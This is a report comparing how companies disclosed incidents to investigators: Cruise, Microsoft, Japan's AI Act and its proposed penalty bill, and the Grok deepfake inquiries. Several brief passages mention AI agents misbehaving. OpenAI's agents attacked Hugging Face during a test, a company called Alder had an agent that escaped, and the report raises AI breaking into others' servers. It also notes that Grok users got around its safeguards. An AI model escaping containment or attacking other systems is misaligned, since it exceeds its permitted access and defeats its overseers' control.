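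Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong and published the firm's report in January 2024. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met the DMV. The firm found that poor internet connections had probably prevented officials from seeing the whole video in some meetings, and that Cruise staff who knew what it showed said nothing. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone.

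The law firm was working for Cruise, which makes it a less reliable judge of the company's intentions. Ten months later Cruise admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. But the lawyers had access to Cruise's internal messages and interviewed dozens of employees, and much of what they found was very embarrassing for the company.

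| Authority | Penalty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspension of driverless permits, October 2023 | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500, 2024 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million, September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000, November 2024 | False report |

The three fines, all for non-cooperation, come to about $2.1 million. Losing its permits cost Cruise much more than these fines for hiding the facts. General Motors, which owned Cruise, had spent more than $10 billion on it. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis a year later.

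Cruise did not describe the dragging at the first meeting, even though regulators could sanction it, so sanctions by themselves don't make companies candid. Under the rule for when companies disclose, one reason is that the regulators' powers increased what Cruise stood to lose by disclosing (D). Driverless taxis were its whole business, and it could have lost its permits immediately if it had given a full account.

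But the rule also implies that hiding the dragging was not worth the risk. Cruise had the event on video, over 100 employees knew, and firefighters had freed the woman from under the car, so the facts were almost certain to come out. According to the lawyers, Cruise's leaders were instead preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the original collision, and nobody took responsibility for telling regulators about the dragging. Larger fines might have made them more attentive, but a company can make this mistake under almost any penalty.

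The Cruise case therefore shows that sanctions don't guarantee candour, but a single case can't show that they don't help. Other companies may have given the same regulators full and prompt accounts because they feared losing their permits, and nobody would have written a report about it. Sanctions also seem to have mattered later, since Cruise commissioned and published the lawyers' review when it badly needed to win back its permits.

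### Microsoft and a board without a subpoena

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They used a stolen signing key to forge the digital passes that Microsoft's email service accepts as proof that someone has logged in. In August, the US government asked the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate.

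The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Microsoft had created the signing key the intruders used in 2016. In 2021 it stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage, and it had no automatic warning when a key got too old. A separate flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts open government ones. The board also interviewed other large cloud companies and found that they had protections Microsoft lacked, which gave it a standard for judging Microsoft that did not depend on Microsoft's own claims.

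The board thanked Microsoft for its "full cooperation", including extensive briefings and written answers. Microsoft could legally have refused, but that would have been awkward. The US government was a major customer as well as a victim. The State Department had discovered the intrusion from its own logs and reported it to Microsoft, so the board could get much of the story elsewhere. Senator Ron Wyden had also asked the Justice Department and the FTC, which do have enforcement powers, to investigate. Microsoft was probably better off helping to explain the hack than leaving that to its victims and competitors.

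On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published a blog post saying that a "crash dump", a file that a computer saves when a program fails, had contained the key and that the hackers had probably found it there. Soon afterwards Microsoft realized that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It told the board this in November but did not correct the public post.

The Cyber Safety Review Board repeatedly asked Microsoft when it would correct the post. Early in the review, Microsoft said the errors were "not material". It also said that describing its plans for the post would reveal privileged legal advice. On 5 March 2024 it promised an update soon, and it published one on 12 March, eight days before the date on the board's report. The correction still described a similar theft as the leading hypothesis.

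The board achieved this through persistent questions and a forthcoming report, without any legal force, but by then customers had relied on a false explanation for six months. For four of those months, the board knew the explanation was false but could not say so without Microsoft's consent under its charter. A similar body for AI incidents should have the power to correct a company's public statement as soon as it learns the statement is wrong.

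The board never established how or when the hackers got the key. Microsoft had tested 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and an attack with a quantum computer, but still had no answer nine months later. A subpoena would not have helped, because Microsoft didn't have the logs needed to answer the question.

Missing logs also made it hard to check what Microsoft told its customers. Microsoft first gave the Commerce Department 21 June 2023 as the date the hackers had taken data, but later logs dated the first access to 6 June. The State Department could spot the intrusion because it paid for a premium licence with detailed records of mailbox access. Commerce did not have that licence, and Microsoft had not collected the same records for it. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide basic security logs to every customer at no extra charge.

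In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report. In January 2025, as the new administration took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's. The board had recently begun investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US phone companies, and never completed that investigation.

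The order covered every advisory committee in the department, so it is not good evidence that anyone was punishing the board for criticizing Microsoft. But it does show that the board was fragile because an executive order had created it. The administration could remove all its members without asking Congress, which had repeatedly kept the Chemical Safety Board funded.

### How the four companies compare

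The table applies the four tests of a candid account to each company.

| Test | Uber | Tesla | Cruise | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No known delay in supplying the crash data | Three days in Katy, but no formal reply to recommendations for about four years | The DMV got the full video 11 days after the crash | Corrected its public account after six months |
| Complete | Detailed software data, but no record of how often it checked on operators | Left out the car's acceleration in Mountain View | Left out the dragging | Answered the board's questions, but had no logs of the theft |
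| Accurate | Motion data matched Volvo's, but other records contradicted the operator | Preliminary findings support its claim about the pedal in Katy | Submitted a false federal report | Published an explanation that it had no evidence for |
| Volunteered | Commissioned an outside safety review | Spoke early when the data favoured it | Published its lawyers' report after losing its permits | Told the board that its post was wrong, but not its customers |

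The investigators' powers don't predict these results. Microsoft gave a board with no legal powers a fuller account than Cruise first gave to regulators that could shut it down. Tesla and Uber behaved differently, although both dealt with the NTSB.

Evidence that the company does not control is more reliable. Streaming records contradicted the operator's account of the Tempe crash, the State Department found the hack in its own logs, and the DMV learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. Investigators could not establish what happened when nobody had kept a record, as with the theft of Microsoft's key.

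Four cases are too few to separate the effect of an investigator's powers from everything else that differed, such as the kind of harm, the company's customers and the people in charge. All four companies operated in the United States, where lying to a federal investigator can be a crime. So even the Microsoft case does not show what companies would tell a government that could not punish them for lying.

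Any list of known cases also omits the incidents that companies successfully concealed. Suppose companies disclose 70 of 100 incidents and hide 30, and outsiders discover one in five of the hidden ones. The public then knows about 76 incidents, including six that companies tried to hide. That is about 8 percent, while the true share is 30 percent. Uber, Cruise and Microsoft each had an incident that outsiders saw within weeks, but when an AI company's agent misbehaves on the company's own servers, the company may be the only one that knows.

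## Japan's AI law: inquiry and guidance without penalties

Japan's AI law, which took full effect on 1 September 2025, lets the government study cases of harm and advise the companies involved, but sets no penalty for companies that ignore the government. It depends on companies volunteering information, as Microsoft did when it told a US review board things it could lawfully have withheld. On 27 November 2026, after some companies had refused to cooperate with its inquiries, the government outlined a bill that would add penalties. It still has to finalize the bill and submit it to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

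### What the Act allows

The Act is mainly meant to promote AI. 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） 内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), a Cabinet Office briefing for the government's legislation bureau, says that Japan lagged behind other countries in AI investment and use, partly because people feared the risks. It cites a poll in which about 80 percent of people who had used AI felt more hope than worry about its spread, while about 70 percent of those who had never used it felt more worry.

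Officials wanted to reassure the public without discouraging companies. They modelled the Act on a 2014 law about medical research that sets out principles and gives the government tasks, a kind of law that rarely contains penalties. They also expected other laws to deal with much of the harm. A later summary, 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), presents the Act as an addition to the criminal code and the laws on particular industries. Someone who uses AI to commit fraud, for example, is still guilty of fraud.

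According to the official bilingual text, Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), Article 16 covers investigation. The government collects information on AI trends and analyses cases in which wrongful or inappropriate development or use of AI has infringed people's rights. It then gives companies and others guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures".

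Article 16 gives officials no right to see documents or question anyone, so they have to rely on the duty to cooperate in Article 7. But the briefing justified this duty by businesses' role in bringing AI research into everyday use, and did not connect it with investigating accidents. Article 25 lets the AI Strategic Headquarters request documents and explanations from ministries and local governments, but the Japanese text uses a softer verb for what it can ask of companies.

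Article 16 also applies more clearly to incidents that cause harm than to near misses. If Alder's customers included people in Japan, officials could analyse a leak of those people's data as an infringement of their rights. As far as anyone knows, the February escape infringed nobody's rights, but officials might still be able to study it because Article 16 also covers general research on AI.

### Why officials might expect companies to follow guidance

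Japanese officials have long influenced companies through "administrative guidance", in which a ministry asks a particular company to do something without ordering it to. Companies often comply because the same ministry makes other decisions that affect them. In 1965 the trade ministry asked steelmakers to cut production, and Sumitomo Metal refused. Sumitomo gave in after the ministry threatened to limit the company's imports of coking coal.

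The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 made this kind of pressure illegal. Guidance depends on the recipient's voluntary cooperation, and officials may not treat a company worse for refusing to follow it. A company can also ask for the guidance in writing. But a company that expects to need subsidies, permits or government contracts may still follow the guidance to avoid annoying a ministry.

The government had some influence of this kind over AI companies. It had made its own AI service available to about 180,000 employees, according to the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). Companies therefore had a reason to cooperate if they wanted to supply the government, and they also had Japanese customers to reassure. This influence is much weaker over a foreign developer that earns most of its money elsewhere and needs no Japanese licence to train a model.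 It is weaker still over the anonymous operator of a deepfake app, who may have no reputation to protect.

### Whether the government can name a company

Publicity could pressure companies that ignore guidance, but the Act has no clause on naming them. Chambers reads Article 16 as allowing the government to publish a company's name when it considers this necessary. The official English summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, supports that reading by listing "guidance, advice and announcement" among the government's tasks. Article 16 mentions only providing information and taking "other necessary measures", so the power to name a company is at best implied.

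Other Japanese laws explicitly let officials name companies that don't comply. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act, for example, lets the labour minister announce that an employer has ignored a recommendation. Without such a clause, officials could probably still warn the public about a dangerous product, but they would have a weaker legal basis for naming a company to punish it for not responding.

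A public warning can make the state liable for damages. During a food poisoning outbreak in 1996, Japan's health ministry announced that radish sprouts might be the source. Sales collapsed, and courts later ordered the state to compensate growers because of the way it had published an uncertain finding. A cautious official might therefore hesitate to name an AI company before establishing the facts, which is difficult if the company won't provide them.

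### The first Article 16 studies

The Cabinet Office started two studies before the AI Strategic Headquarters existed and presented the results in September 2025. 内閣府's *ＡＩ法に基づく調査研究等について* summarizes them.

| | Sexual deepfake tools | AI in hiring and staff appraisal |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Checks of about 50 web apps, a survey of downloadable apps, press reports and information from a victims' charity | Interviews with several leading developers and several companies that used their systems, plus published surveys |
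| Main finding | Only a few of the web apps still worked, but some downloadable apps could also make such images | No major problems so far |
| Next step | Keep monitoring and consider measures with other ministries | Keep monitoring and consider measures if necessary |

The deepfake study found that cloud companies had stopped most of the web apps for breaking their terms of use, either by suspending the apps or by telling the operators to shut down the feature. This supports soft law, since private companies had removed many harmful products without a government order. But officials also found at least 10,000 downloadable apps for making images and videos, some of which could produce sexual deepfakes. Nobody can switch off such an app once a user has downloaded it. Teenagers could use the apps because instructions were so easy to find. People mostly shared the images in closed online groups,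 and officials conceded that they probably couldn't see how far the images had spread.

The hiring study relied much more on what companies said. The developers that officials interviewed had taken steps to make their systems fair and transparent, and the employers said that people made the final decisions. Officials acknowledged that newer products from other companies might be made with less care. This is the selection problem that the disclosure models predict, because companies with good practices have more reason to agree to an interview. The risk was also fairly small at the time. According to one survey the officials cited, the use of AI in staff appraisal was 11 percent in Japan, compared with 36 percent in the European Union and 90 percent in the United States.

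Neither study reconstructed an incident at a particular company, so they provide little evidence of how candid a company would be after one. A harder test came in January 2026, when the government made a request to X about sexual images made with its chatbot, Grok.

A Cabinet Office working group disclosed that, by November, some companies had not cooperated with Article 16 inquiries, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). It didn't name the companies or the inquiries.

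### How the government changed its mind

In May 2026, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* called the Act "a starting point, not a destination", but argued that regulation alone couldn't make AI safe. The party wanted to combine rules with technical controls, such as model evaluations and audits, and better public understanding of AI.

The government then revised its AI Basic Plan about six months after adopting the first one. It was responding to rapid progress in AI and the growing risk of AI-driven cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to a Jiji Press report relayed in Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. In the new plan, dated July 2026, the government proposed no penalties but promised quicker Article 16 studies, a continuous review of the Act, and more technical staff for Japan's AI Safety Institute,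 which evaluates models.

On 18 August an expert panel also approved draft principles for companies that develop or provide generative AI, aimed at transparency amid worries about copyright. The principles had no legal force and no penalties. *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper しんぶん赤旗, attacked them as toothless.

The working group met for the first time on 28 October. Its seven members were three professors, two lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) describes the minutes, which don't identify speakers. One comment was that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked only in some cases, and that the law might now need to compel some disclosures. Another was that Article 16 assumes an infringement has already happened, so it was unclear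 whether officials could ask for reports when there was only a risk of one.

A member also pointed out that industry laws mostly regulate how people use AI and do not cover its development or testing. This gap was serious because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

On 11 November officials gave the group a first draft that set out a duty to take safety measures and provided for reports to the government, recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. The duty would apply only to powerful AI and specified risks. IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), a Chinese account of a Kyodo News report, says the government wanted a way to deal with malicious companies that refused to talk.

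A fuller draft on 18 November separated two kinds of report that the first draft had combined. Companies would have to report serious harm themselves, and the government could also demand information from them. The working group considered it essential for the government to get information quickly when serious harm had occurred or was possible. It also cited growing concern about AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons and unexpected behaviour by AI systems, as well as the legal duties that California and the European Union already imposed.

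### What the bill would punish

The working group rejected direct penalties for developing or using AI, or for failing to prevent harm, but proposed "indirect" penalties for companies that didn't respond to government demands. The table combines the November drafts with press reports on the bill outline.

| What the company does | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Its AI causes a serious incident | No penalty for the incident itself |
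| It fails to report a serious incident | A penalty under the 18 November draft |
| It refuses a demand for information | A penalty under the 18 November draft |
| It takes inadequate safety measures | A recommendation to improve |
| It ignores the recommendation | An order |
| It disobeys the order | A penalty |

Press reports on the final outline differ about the second and third rows. Jiji's report, in Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), includes a duty to report serious incidents but mentions penalties only for businesses that disobey orders. Kyodo's report, in IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), describes penalties for companies that fail to take safety measures or report serious incidents, but also says the government would first recommend changes and then order them. The difference strongly affects whether companies have reason to disclose incidents, because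 if they can be penalised only for disobeying orders, a company could stay silent about an incident without risking a penalty until officials found out and ordered it to act.

An order to improve safety goes further than penalties for refusing information, which only punish non-cooperation. It lets the government demand a remedy and punish a company that won't provide one. Japan would therefore have more than investigative powers over the companies the bill covers, though it still couldn't fine them for an incident.

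The safety duty would require companies to make their AI refuse to explain cyberattack methods or how to make biological weapons, for example, and to prevent it from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers. According to Kyodo, the bill would cover companies that have a certain number of users in Japan and offer high-performance AI services that could cause serious incidents, but the government has yet to set the detailed criteria. Users would not face penalties.

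The working group wrote that foreign services should "naturally" fall under the rules if people in Japan use them to a certain extent. Enforcing this may be difficult because a Japanese court can't easily compel a company whose staff and servers are all in California. Members worried that domestic companies would then bear the cost of complying with rules that their foreign competitors could ignore.

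The maximum penalties are also uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen, about $628,000, for disobeying orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. It also says officials could inspect companies with inadequate safety measures on site. Neither the Jiji nor the Kyodo report includes these details, and the draft of 18 November didn't specify the type or size of the penalties, so the details may change or prove wrong.

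### How the penalties might affect a company's choice

If the reported amount is right, the fine is small for a frontier developer. EU law allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and California's law allows up to $1 million. In the earlier example, disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million, and hiding it has an expected cost of $4.5 million. Adding a $628,000 penalty (S in the rule) raises the expected cost of hiding it only to about $4.7 million. The fine would have to be about 29 times larger to change the company's decision.

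The other measures could matter more. A manager who might go to prison has a personal reason to answer, even if the company can afford the fine. Inspections would increase the chance that the facts emerge even if the company does not answer (p in the rule), provided that the activity logs are in Japan or officials can access them from there.

Suppose Alder has millions of users in Japan. At present, it can answer an official inquiry in two pages and leave out the alert of 4 March. If the 18 November draft became law, Alder would risk a penalty for refusing a demand for its alerts, and it would have to report the February escape if the escape counted as serious. It probably wouldn't count, because it caused no known harm, so officials would still have to think to ask about it.

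The test might also fall outside the rules, because the draft applies to companies that provide AI services and Alder's agent was not yet a service. Kyodo's example of AI breaking into another company's servers suggests that the government wants to cover such cases, but whether the rules do so will depend on their final wording.

### The case for keeping soft law

The working group still proposed leaving most risks to existing laws and guidelines, and said Japan had no need to change its basic policy of promoting AI. Members warned that companies might hold back from useful work if they couldn't tell whether the rules applied to them. A threshold based on computing power, as in the European Union and California, would be clear, but a member argued that it would soon be outdated because powerful models will need less computing power in future.

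The six companies the group consulted on 11 November were divided. Anthropic's Japanese branch said voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted other countries to accept the same reports. Google warned against a rigid approach and wanted to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. Under such a limit, OpenAI might not have had to tell Japan about the attack on Hugging Face. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked the government to demand only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. The Cabinet Office didn't publish OpenAI's submission.

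Penalties could also make some conversations with officials less open. Under Article 16, an engineer can explain a mistake to officials who have no power to issue orders. Under the bill, the same explanation could lead to an order, so the company's lawyers would want to check it first. The US system reduces this problem by separating the NTSB from the FAA, but the Japanese drafts would let the government both collect the facts and issue orders. The working group promised to consider how to protect trade secrets, which would help a company worried about competitors, but one worried about lawsuits would also need a restriction on how its disclosures could be used.

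This argument is strongest for companies that are already willing to talk. It is weak for companies that refused to cooperate, because officials got nothing from them under the softer system either.

### How much the reversal proves

The refusals are direct evidence that some companies won't answer when a legal duty to cooperate carries no penalty. But the working group didn't say how many companies refused or helped. The system worked fairly well if two out of 50 refused, but badly if it was two out of three. It also matters whether the companies that refused were major developers or operators of deepfake apps, who might ignore a fine too. And the officials who reported the refusals were arguing for stronger powers, so they had a reason to emphasize them.

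While the Act was in force, models became much better at hacking, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and foreign governments started enforcing their own rules. These changes might have led Japan to want safety duties and orders even if every company had answered every question, so the bill does not only reflect how well Article 16 worked.

The Act also fell short of a no-blame accident board because it gave nobody the power to preserve evidence or enter a building, and it didn't protect what witnesses said. Japan already had a stronger model in its Consumer Safety Investigation Commission. The government could have copied the commission's powers and left safety orders for later, which would have tested whether better fact-finding was enough.

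## The Grok image inquiries: one incident under different powers

In January 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office was one of many authorities that asked Elon Musk's companies about sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok. xAI develops the chatbot, which is built into X, a social network run by its sister company X Corp. Some of the authorities could fine the companies, while others could only recommend changes. They all asked about the same conduct within a few weeks, so their results allow an unusually direct comparison of different powers.

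On 23 December 2025, xAI started adding an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. Soon afterwards, users had Grok turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised ones. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million such images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children. The companies said that users had deliberately got around the safeguards. But campaigners had seen the risk months earlier. Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), a letter dated 5 January, cites a request by fifteen groups the previous August for an investigation of Grok's image tool.

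### What each authority asked and what came back

| Authority | Power | Request | Reply | Published result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Cabinet Office | Requests and guidance, with no penalties | Improve safeguards and describe them in writing | None by 16 January | None known |
| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Can compel evidence but only recommend changes | Explain safeguards and count harmful images | Written answers, with some figures missing | Full findings, 11 June |
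| Ofcom (UK) | Binding questions and large fines | Explain how the images spread | First reply by 9 January, contents unpublished | Updates only |
| European Commission | Binding questions and large fines | Show that X assessed Grok's risks | Unpublished | None |
| California's attorney general | Subpoenas and lawsuits | Stop, and confirm the steps taken within five days | Unpublished | None known |

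Japan had the weakest powers. It asked X in writing how the company prevented images that violated people's privacy and other rights, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026). On 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said that X had not responded and that Japan would consider legal measures if nothing improved, according to The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Bernama reported that the Cabinet Office could also issue guidance under the AI law, but X could have ignored that too.

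Earlier in the month, X's Japanese company had publicly promised to freeze the accounts of people who made illegal images and to work with the police, according to Tokyo Weekender. The statement addressed users' conduct but did not explain why X's own safeguards had failed. By the time Onoda spoke, xAI had also restricted image editing, so Japan had got part of the product change it wanted but no answers. If X replied later, the reply does not seem to be public. In November, officials disclosed that some companies had refused to cooperate but did not say whether X was one of them.

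X answered Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, much faster. Ofcom contacted the company on 5 January and had a reply by 9 January, before opening a formal investigation. Ofcom (2026) recorded a subsequent freedom-of-information request for the reply, but Ofcom's later updates on the case don't describe the reply's contents. In the United States, Pennsylvania's attorney general praised xAI's "willingness to meet in recent days", according to Legal Reader.

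So the companies engaged with authorities that could punish them but, at least at first, ignored Japan's, which had no power to do so. Market size probably doesn't explain the difference, because Japan is one of X's largest markets. But Onoda may have spoken only days after Japan sent its request, so the contrast could be weaker than it looks.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded on 16 January that xAI stop creating and distributing the images, citing state laws on deepfake pornography, child abuse material and unfair business practices (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). A week later, a coalition of 35 attorneys general asked xAI how it would prevent new images, remove existing ones and let users stop Grok from editing their pictures (D.C. Attorney General, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of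 Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*).

In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, alleging that the way the companies built Grok had led to the spread of the images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Focal News' *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery* (2026) reports that the company said it condemned such content. If the cases go ahead, the states can demand internal documents that the companies would not hand over in response to a letter.

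French prosecutors went further and searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. They came to suspect that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

### What Canada found out

Philippe Dufresne, Canada's Privacy Commissioner, published the most detailed account. He cannot impose fines or compel changes of policy, according to The American Bazaar's *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over deepfake images* (2026). But PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law, lets him summon witnesses, take evidence under oath, demand records and enter business premises. Obstructing him is an offence punishable by a fine of up to C$100,000. Cases can also go to the Federal Court, which can order a company to change its practices. His office took Facebook there in 2020. His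 powers are therefore much closer to the NTSB's than to those of Japan's Cabinet Office.

Dufresne opened his inquiry on 15 January and reported less than five months later. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), both companies broke the law by using people's images without valid consent and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The companies disagreed, arguing that users were responsible for what they generated.

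The most revealing evidence came from the companies' own privacy assessments, which were supposed to identify risks in advance. X had assessed the image model that Grok used from December 2024, but it didn't update the assessment for the next model, Grok Imagine, until March 2026, about eight months after xAI released that model and more than two months after the scandal began. In its own assessment, xAI did not separately consider the @Grok account, which posts its images publicly by default. It also rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk and did not consider that many users might make them.

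Dufresne also established that the companies didn't introduce their main technical restrictions until 8 January, although they said they had started a crisis protocol on 28 December. X nevertheless wrote in its updated assessment that the incident showed the protocol was effective. The evidence for the start date comes mainly from the companies themselves. The @Grok account posted an apology for one image on 28 December, but a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what the staff knew.

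The companies' numbers were much less useful. X said it had removed 126 posts by 6 March after reports from users in Canada. That count includes only images that people reported and X took down, which may be a tiny share of those that existed. If 1 percent of the estimated 3 million images had reached people in Canada, the total would be 30,000, about 240 times as many. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar count for its standalone app and website. As in Dye's model, outsiders can't easily tell whether that is true.

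X also said its changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but Dufresne pointed out that outsiders didn't know the original number. Halving the violations could leave 500 a day or 50,000, depending on where they started. He had only the companies' written answers and public sources as evidence, so he could do little to check such claims. He declined to estimate the number of images himself.

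The companies accepted four of his five recommendations. They agreed to yearly independent audits of their safeguards, regular monitoring, a better process for anticipating privacy problems and a progress report. They also promised him quarterly reports with statistics. They rejected the recommendation to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that its safeguards worked, which was the one most likely to lose them users and revenue.

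Dufresne said the companies had not yet shown that their safeguards were effective, and left the matter unresolved. In the same week, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

### Whether Canada relied on other countries' powers

Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had published findings on Grok by June, so Canada could not have obtained evidence from them through public sources. But it may have benefited indirectly from their powers. X and xAI knew that European regulators could demand the same facts and fine them for a false answer, so giving Canada a different account would have been risky.

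The privacy assessments may also exist partly because of EU law, which requires companies to write them for high-risk uses of personal data. Canada could read them even though PIPEDA does not require private companies to write them. A government with weak powers can gain a lot from another country's record-keeping rules, as long as the company is willing to share the records.

EU law also made some evidence public without an investigator's request, because very large platforms must publish yearly reports on the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had published three of these reports without assessing Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". This fits what Canada found in xAI's own assessment.

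### Why the stronger regulators have published less

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January. It is examining whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok and submitted a special report beforehand, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The investigation had no outcome as of 3 December. X has reason to take the investigation seriously, because the EU fined it €120 million in a separate case in late 2025 and accepted its proposed remedies the following July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

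Ofcom's investigation, which it opened on 12 January, is also unfinished. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), a case page last updated in October, says Ofcom has used its formal powers to gather extensive information. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it must first give X its provisional findings and a chance to respond. It had not issued provisional findings by October.

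A regulator that can impose a fine this large needs a case that will survive in court, and it must limit what it reveals in the meantime. Canada's commissioner could publish sooner because his findings impose no penalties or obligations. For most of a year, the public has learned much more about X from him than from Ofcom, although Ofcom may well know more about the company.

Ofcom could issue fines, but its remit did not cover the whole incident. In February, Ofcom (2026) said the Online Safety Act did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through a search. Britain's privacy regulator opened a separate investigation of both companies on the same day. Canada's privacy law already covered both companies, so Dufresne could ask xAI about its standalone app.

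### Who can take credit for the changes to Grok

| Date | Change by X or xAI | Government action around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December | Crisis protocol and searches for harmful images | No known formal inquiry |
| 8 January | @Grok blocks requests for sexualised deepfakes and makes images only for paying users | Ofcom had contacted X on 5 January |
| 14 January | The same blocks apply to Grok within X and the standalone service | Ofcom had opened its case on 12 January, and California announced one on 14 January |
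| 16 and 22 January | Stricter guidelines for X's safety staff | Canada opened its inquiry on 15 January, and California sent its letter on 16 January |
| By June | New filters, and further limits on free users | Canada had shared its preliminary findings |
| By October | Tighter age checks for pornography on X | Ofcom had told X about a gap |

Canada and the European Commission opened their formal investigations after xAI had made its main changes, so those investigations can't have prompted them. Bonta's letter also came too late, and in it he acknowledged the steps xAI had just taken, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026). California's announcement on 14 January is harder to rule out as a cause, because it came in the morning, Pacific time, and xAI announced its wider restrictions late that day.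 xAI would have struggled to build new filters in a few hours, but it had already built these for @Grok and only had to extend them.

Of the inquiries in the table, Ofcom's has the best claim to have prompted the restrictions, since the first ones came three days after it first contacted X. But other governments were pressing X in the same week. On 2 January, India's IT ministry gave it 72 hours to act, and on 8 January the European Commission ordered it to keep its documents about Grok. Between the two rounds of restrictions, US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Governments can also block a service, which hurts the company immediately, without an investigation or a fine. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by the time Ofcom opened its case, according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*.

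Newspapers were covering the story daily, victims were starting to sue, and the companies had investors to consider. SpaceX took over xAI's parent company in February, and when it later filed to go public, it estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reported.

AI Forensics, a nonprofit, found that more than half of the Grok images it sampled between 25 December and 1 January contained people in minimal clothing. By 13 to 14 January the share was close to 10 percent. Most of that fall happened before Bonta's letter or any action by Canada or the European Commission could have contributed to it. Clothing is only a rough measure of harm, and users may have been losing interest anyway.

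Comparing countries doesn't help much either, because xAI applied its main filters to all users. But on 14 January it said it would also block images of real people in revealing clothes in countries where such images were illegal. This suggests it was considering what each country banned as well as which authorities were investigating.

The later changes are easier to attribute. X and xAI described their new filters and limits on free users in response to Canada's preliminary findings, but other regulators were still investigating, and xAI might already have planned some of the changes. Ofcom has the clearest case, although it concerned pornography on X rather than Grok's images. Ofcom found that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography without proving the user's age, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it.

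Ofcom had announced in February that its staff would test X and Grok using the regulator's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom hasn't said whether those tests revealed the gap in the age checks. But any government can open accounts and try a public product, as Japanese officials did when they checked about 50 deepfake apps. Japan could have used results from such tests to challenge X on specific failures in January, without waiting for the company to reply.

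## The AI agent incidents of 2026: what companies disclosed and who asked

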